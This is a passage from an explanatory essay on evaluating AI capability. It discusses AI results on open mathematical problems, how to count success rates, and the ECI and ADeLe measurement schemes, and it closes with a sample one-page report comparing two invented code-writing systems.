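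Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) gives a fuller account of another result. A member of staff who isn't a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in August. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When told to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and proved that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, raising the proven minimum from 41.6%.

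Only two of the copies developed the key ideas. Another 13 contributed to them, 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, and the rest checked the work or wrote it up. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens. The central step combines two existing lines of research through a single inequality. So the discovery took a large volume of output, and an expert can state its key step in a few sentences. The only detail Anthropic gives about the Jacobian process is that the prompt included similar encouragement. With the same figures for that result, we could answer most of the questions about it.

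### An algorithm for 3-SAT

*3-SAT* is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Brute force tries all 2^n combinations of values for n variables, which is about 10^30 for 100 variables. In *CSE 599I Course Notes*, Beame (2024) described the best algorithms for this family of problems as barely better than brute force in the worst case. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is the conjecture that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

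OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were the square root of n, for example (the algorithm's actual running time is different), a problem with 10,000 variables would take a 31-digit number of steps, compared with a 3,011-digit number for brute force.

A computer-checked proof shows that the algorithm works on every 3-SAT problem, so it is a general method however many failed attempts came before it, just as the greedy program for Roman numerals is general whoever wrote it. Judging whether the AI found the algorithm through brute-force scale or conceptual generalisation requires separate evidence.

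Some of that evidence came within days, when researchers posted simpler proofs, as Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports. Specialists had therefore been able to extract the essential argument and restate it. Anthropic also posted a refutation, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The company reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI released its work. Two companies' models reached the same result separately, which makes a one-in-a-million accident unlikely and suggests that a system that knew the existing literature well could reach the necessary ideas.

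Many other results had assumed the hypothesis to show that particular problems are hard, and the refutation removes their support. These consequences of the theorem don't show that the algorithm's idea applies to other problems. To show that, someone would have to use the idea to solve a different problem faster. To compare the discovery with the unit distance result, an evaluator would also need to know how many runs failed and how much computing each company used.

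### How many Erdős problems did AI fail to solve?

A list of successes is not enough to calculate a success rate. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collects 50 claims that AI helped to settle an open problem, 14 of them related to Erdős, but nobody knows how many problems people tried to solve with AI without success. Erdős's problems are the best set for counting failures, because the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on one website and several groups have worked through them systematically.

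In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that "open" on that list roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. The list had 685 open problems in October 2025, and they found published solutions to ten others that nobody had marked as solved.

The same issue came up after AI systems began to write proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that Erdős problem 397 was a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. There is better evidence that the solution to problem 728 was new. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem that an AI system was recognised as solving autonomously, and a forum member with a good record of finding earlier solutions searched for one and found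 none. However, the problem was minor and was solved with known methods.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent that writes and revises proofs, went through 700 problems listed as open. People sometimes cite its success rate as 13 out of 700. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) objects that the 13 include solutions Aletheia found in the literature, and that nobody had independently checked that all 700 were open. Aletheia solved four open problems on its own.

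*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports the most controlled test. Bloom chose in advance the 68 open conjectures he considered most difficult and interesting, each one whose solution would be worth a paper in a leading journal. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. The paper also cites an earlier run in which Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent attempted 353 statements from Erdős problems.

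| Run | Attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | 700 problems listed as open | 4 | 0.6% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent | 353 formal statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 selected conjectures | 2 | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 68 selected conjectures | 5 | 7% |

The rows don't form a trend, because the problems differ greatly in difficulty. Tsoukalas and colleagues' nine statements came from only seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved four of them. The rates are much higher on easier questions. In the second round of First Proof, which uses questions that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, at least one AI system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten questions.

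The last row includes extra attempts, some with larger budgets. The extra attempts and the original test together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved. The results varied widely between conjectures. GPT-6 Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three each. It failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 others. If its average chance of success on those attempts had been above 1.7%, the probability of failing all of them would have been below 5%.

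The model solved two of the conjectures on every attempt, so pass@k is flat for them. Extra attempts clearly helped on the others it solved. It did not solve most of the list at these budgets. The test may understate its mathematical ability, because a model can have a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, especially when the argument depends on earlier theorems that nobody has yet translated into Lean.

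### Recombination or new ideas?

Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model behind the unit distance proof "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). Bloom sees the construction as a natural, though highly non-trivial, extension of Erdős's grid. To find it, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help and know the relevant theory. Few people met all four conditions. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine mathematicians, thinks that a suitable group of experts would have found the counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one.

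Shankar disagrees that AI is only a helper, arguing that the proof shows models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas" and of carrying them through. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size and made no progress. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found that approach intimidating and thought it would probably fail. He warns that people are tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

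Everyone involved accepts that the tools were known and that nobody had combined them in this way. They disagree about whether choosing and combining the right tools counts as having an idea. Mathematicians usually say it does when a colleague does it, and Gowers would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. An evaluator who requires entirely new tools before crediting an AI system with ideas should apply the same standard to people.

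Gowers's test of how many hints an expert would need makes the disagreement a question of degree. He guesses that an expert would have needed fairly few to find the unit distance proof, starting with "look for a counterexample". He thinks an expert would have needed many more to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's earlier proof on the related distinct distances problem, because it brought in several surprising ideas that mathematicians later used to solve other problems.

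Gowers first thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and he was relieved to learn that it had disproved it, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, while a proof seemed to need a major new idea. That reassurance has since weakened, because three of GPT-6 Astra's five results on Bloom's list were proofs. One was of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which states that a network with enough links must contain every branching pattern of a given size. Adamczewski and Bloom still caution that even a famous problem can be solved with a small change to existing methods, and that experts need time to recognise a significant new idea.

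Controlled tests of invention, such as the planned ARC-AGI-4, may eventually help. In the meantime, an evaluator can estimate the length of the hints by experiment, giving a weaker model one hint at a time until it solves the problem. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the unit distance conjecture when given a small hint. Measuring how much the hint contributed would require an equal number of runs without it, and some with an unhelpful hint.

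## Reporting capability on both counts

By this stage an evaluator may have scores, cost curves, results on changed problems, game records and programs. The people who have to act on this evidence, such as a purchasing manager or a regulator, will probably read one page. The right contents for that page depend on what the evaluator means by capability, and researchers disagree about that.

### Results, breadth or learning

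One view is that only results matter, however the system gets them. Its supporters often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), in which Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more and more computing had beaten methods built on human knowledge. When massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess complained that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people played. An evaluator who had marked chess programs down for relying on massive search would have favoured the less successful approach. Search and learning later won at Go, and statistical methods won in speech recognition.

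But the essay is about how to build AI systems, not how to measure them. General methods can still produce a narrow system such as Deep Blue, which couldn't play Go. Sutton's later views give even less support to judging systems by results alone. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he told Patel that nothing in the standard way of training networks makes them generalise well. He also described the bitter lesson as an observation about one period, which need not hold for the next 70 years. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they use enormous amounts of computing but depend on a finite supply of human text.

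Sutton also told Patel that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere". That looks too strong now that GPT-6 Astra has finished nearly all the levels in the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than the median human player.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators should measure breadth and reliability rather than "intelligence", which has no agreed definition. They propose measuring *generality*, a system's average performance over the tasks it will face. They note that a model's score on ARC puzzles is a poor guide to whether users prefer it. In their example, a robot designed for handball and badminton fails at polo.

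The obvious difficulty is that nobody knows next year's tasks, or how often each will come up. Dhar and colleagues also recognise that an average can hide a lot, since one system may fail on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. They therefore plot the success rate ψ(h) at each level of difficulty h, and define generality as 1/S, where

S² = ∫ (h − m)² ψ(h) dh

and m is the average difficulty, weighted by the success rate.

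Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. A system that solves everything up to 5 and nothing beyond it has a generality of 0.31. One that solves half the tasks at every level has the same average score but a generality of only 0.15, which seems right because its failures are harder to predict. But a system that solves everything up to 10 has a generality of 0.11, the lowest of the three. The formula can give a high score for a sharp cut-off even when it comes early, so the generality score means little unless a report also states the difficulty of the tasks the system could solve.

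Chollet argues that we should measure how efficiently a system learns. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from an AI news site, gives an example. Its author passed a driving test after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven over 130,000 times as far on real roads alone.

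Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed give the best reason to care about this. They argue that the world is far too large and varied for any training set to cover, so a useful agent has to keep learning about the particular part it works in. A new employee, for example, has to learn what each client likes and can't get that from general reading.

The comparison with the learner driver is less fair than it looks. A teenager starts with many years of practice at seeing and moving, plus whatever evolution supplied. Waymo also has to gather its experience only once, because it can copy what the system learns to every car. Spread over a fleet of 10,000 cars, 200 million miles is 20,000 miles per car. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone told Transformer that people may not be better at learning in general, only at learning things that matter in the human world. A system that learns slowly can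 still be the best available for a job it has already learned.

### One number for every model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is closest to the first view, since it uses only benchmark results. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale. This helps because few models have taken all the same tests, and older tests become so easy that they no longer separate new models. If one model has taken tests 1 and 2 and another has taken tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 help put all three tests on the same scale.

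Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the table of scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify.

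For example, the ARC-AGI benchmark has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6, or 0.97, and the expected score is 72%. WeirdML has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same model's expected score is 59%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. A rise of ten percentage points on one benchmark therefore can't be compared directly with the same rise on another.

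A single scale is useful for following progress over several years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses it to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations. The scale is less useful for choosing a system, because a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns. The formula also doesn't include cost or the number of attempts, so a point gained through a thousand retries counts as much as one gained through a better idea.

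### Why do all the scores rise together?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is necessary for one number to summarise 41 benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones.

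Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first sum captured about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was barely distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they did well as agents but poorly at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude, which is why the title calls it "Claudiness".

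The essay offers two explanations for the common factor, and the benchmark scores look much the same under either. There may be one deep ability, so that improving it helps with every task. Or there may be many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want all of them.

Suppose a developer releases a model every year for five years and each time pays for new training data in two unrelated skills. The scores for both skills rise from 10 to 50 in steps of ten, with random errors of about five points. The correlation between the scores will be about 0.9, even though learning one skill didn't help with the other.

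So the common factor lets one number rank models fairly well on existing benchmarks. But a high ECI doesn't show that a model will do well at something its developers never trained it for, which is what a forecast about unfamiliar work needs. The essay treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models were not exceptional at mathematics. It suggests testing whether an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark also follows the common factor, but notes that nobody outside the companies knows what counts as unusual for a model. A developer could run a cleaner experiment by training a model on one skill alone and checking whether its other skills improve.

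### A profile of abilities

A profile gives a separate number for each ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for producing such profiles called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels").

The first step was to rate questions on ADeLe's 18 scales, which start at 0 and have a top category for level 5 and above. Eleven scales cover kinds of thinking, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86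 with ratings agreed by five people.

The next step is to test a model on these questions and plot its success rate against the level of each demand. The plot for each demand uses only questions on which no other demand has a higher level, so that other demands don't interfere. The model's *ability* is the level at which the fitted curve reaches 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B, ability in natural science was 4.3, and its average score on the questions in that plot was 62%. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest questions would lower the average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

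A profile can then show why a system fails a task. Suppose a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the task requires 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2, a gap that a single average would hide.

To make more exact predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the 18 ratings and a measure of how easily someone could guess the answer. They judged it by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a random question the AI system got right than to a random question it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over 15 language models, the AUROC was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions matched the simple model on familiar tasks, but scored 0.79 on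 new tasks and did much worse on new benchmarks.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, gives the accuracy of these predictions as about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure is probably the AUROC, which was 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models on familiar tasks, rather than the share of predictions that were right. Always predicting that GPT-4o would succeed would have been right 71% of the time.

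The profiles also show that ability on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size, while models that reasoned at length before answering gained most in logic, abstraction and, surprisingly, understanding other minds. The same work helps explain why studies disagree about whether AI can reason. Microsoft reports that one model can score above 90% on an undemanding "reasoning" test and below 15% on a demanding one.

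The ADeLe Team argues that the ECI has two basic weaknesses: it has only one dimension, and its scale depends on which models and benchmarks it includes. Both criticisms are fair, though the second matters less if a report dates the index and compares only scores from the same version. ADeLe's scales stay fixed as new models appear, but they depend on written descriptions and on the model that applies them. A different rater might place the same question half a level higher.

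The first version of ADeLe is also dated, because it covers only text and has too few very hard questions to find the limits of strong models. When Zhou and colleagues moved to new benchmarks, the AUROC fell most for reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so ADeLe needs harder questions before anyone can rely on its forecasts for them.

### Matching the measure to the decision

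Whether a system can do harm or useful work today depends on its results at a budget someone would really spend. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a computer network on each attempt, and each attempt costs $2. Making 300 independent attempts would cost $600 and give a 95% chance of at least one success. The attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, so no separate verifier is needed. A safety evaluator who reported only the 1%, or dismissed the 95% as brute force, would badly understate the danger.

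A hospital that wants a system to summarise patients' records, by contrast, has no automatic check for a missing allergy, so a correct summary among 300 attempts is no use to it. It needs to know how often the first summary is right.

Forecasts of a system's performance on unfamiliar work depend on how well it generalises. If a company plans to move into a field with little public data, a high score on familiar tasks is weak evidence of how well the system will perform there, even if it achieved that score with few resources.

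| Decision | What to look at first |
|---|---|
| Could this system help an attacker this year? | Success within the attacker's budget, using the best harness available |
| Should we use it for our routine work? | Accuracy and cost on a sample of that work, with the checks we really have |
| Will it cope with a new line of work? | Accuracy far from the training data, the drop on changed problems, and learning efficiency |
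| How fast is the field moving? | A single scale such as the ECI |
| Why does it fail at this task? | A profile such as ADeLe's |

### A one-page report

The form below has a row for each of the main tests from the earlier sections. Above the table, an evaluator should record the model's version, the harness, the number of attempts, who or what picked the final answer, and what the developer has disclosed about the training data.

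Alder and Birch are invented systems that write small business programs. Both score 80% on the same 500 tasks, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Of these tasks, 300 are close to known training material, 100 are at a middle distance and 100 are far from it. For comparison, a group of programmers did the same tasks without preparation.

| | Alder | Birch | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $1 a task | 80% | 80% | 72%, at normal pay |
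| Score at $0.10 and at $10 | 48% and 91% | 76% and 82% | |
| Near, middle and far tasks, at $1 | 96%, 70%, 42% | 83%, 78%, 73% | 75%, 70%, 65% |
| Drop when the details change | 22 points | 5 points | 4 points |
| Practice tasks needed to reach 70% on a new kind of work | 60 | 8 | 6 |
| Programs that needed only a small edit after a change request | 14 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 33 of 40 |

Alder's score falls by 54 points from near tasks to far ones, while the scores of Birch and the people both fall by 10, so extra difficulty accounts for less than a fifth of Alder's decline. Alder also gains much more from a larger budget and loses much more when details change. Alder seems to rely heavily on familiar cases and repeated attempts, though the form can't prove it.

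For routine work, the buyer should still choose Alder. If 95% of a company's tasks resemble the near group and 5% resemble the far group, Alder will get

0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 42% = 93.3%

of them right, and Birch 82.5%. For a company with 20% near tasks and 80% far ones, Alder gets 52.8% and Birch 75%. The two systems break even when about 70% of the tasks are near. The equal scores at the top of the form came from this test's particular mix of tasks, and a different mix would have produced a winner.

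The other rows can change the decision. If a new project has only 50 tasks, Birch will reach a reasonable standard after the first eight, while Alder will not reach it before the project ends. Of Alder's 40 programs, 26 needed more than a small edit, which matters if the company expects to keep its programs for years but not if it discards them after one use.

A company with routine work and only ten cents to spend on each task needs the near group's scores at that price, which the form doesn't give. Birch scores 76% overall at ten cents and Alder scores 48%, but Alder could still do well on routine work. Its 48% is 240 of 500 tasks, and if all of those were near tasks, it would have solved 80% of the near group. A regulator who wants to know what people could do with these systems today should look at Alder's 91% at $10 a task, and shouldn't discount that score even though much of it came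 from retries.

### How the report can mislead

The two systems may not have had equal harnesses. GPT-6 Astra, at its maximum reasoning setting, gained about 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize changed the harness. If Alder's developer spent months tuning a harness for business programs and Birch's developer supplied a plain one, we can learn little about the models themselves from their equal scores. Epoch AI's summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists fair comparison of scores as work still to be done, so the ECI has this problem too. The best remedy is to report each system's score with a shared plain harness and with the best harness anyone has built for it, along with the work that went into each harness.

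Missing information about training data is a more serious problem, because it affects the rows that are supposed to measure generalisation. Suppose that 60 of the 100 far tasks were in Birch's training data, and that it solved 57 of them. Its 73% on far tasks would then include only 16 successes on the 40 unfamiliar tasks, or 40%. That is slightly worse than Alder's 42%, so there would no longer be a case for choosing Birch for new work. Birch may also need only eight practice tasks because it had practised something similar before the test.

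An evaluator who can't see the training data should therefore state how distance from it was estimated. ADeLe rates how unusual each question is, which gives one estimate, but the ratings come from GPT-4o, not from a record of another model's training data. New tasks based on a private source, such as a company's unpublished procedures, are safer. If Birch scores close to 73% on a few dozen of these, the figure on the form is much easier to believe.

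Finally, once buyers start to compare systems on these rows, developers will train for them. They can generate changed versions of standard problems, lookalike games and programs that have to accommodate common change requests. This can help, because training on enough variations may be what makes a network learn a rule, as it seems to have done for the taxi network trained on random routes. But a model could also learn to handle the usual kinds of change and still fail on a new kind. Epoch AI's essay on benchmark scores raises the same possibility on a larger scale, since developers may be able to keep improving every score by adding more kinds of task to the training data, with little help from generalisation.

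An evaluator can check for this by leaving one kind of change off the published form and using a different one each year. If developers have trained only for the published changes, a system's score will drop by about 5 points on those and by much more on the unpublished one.
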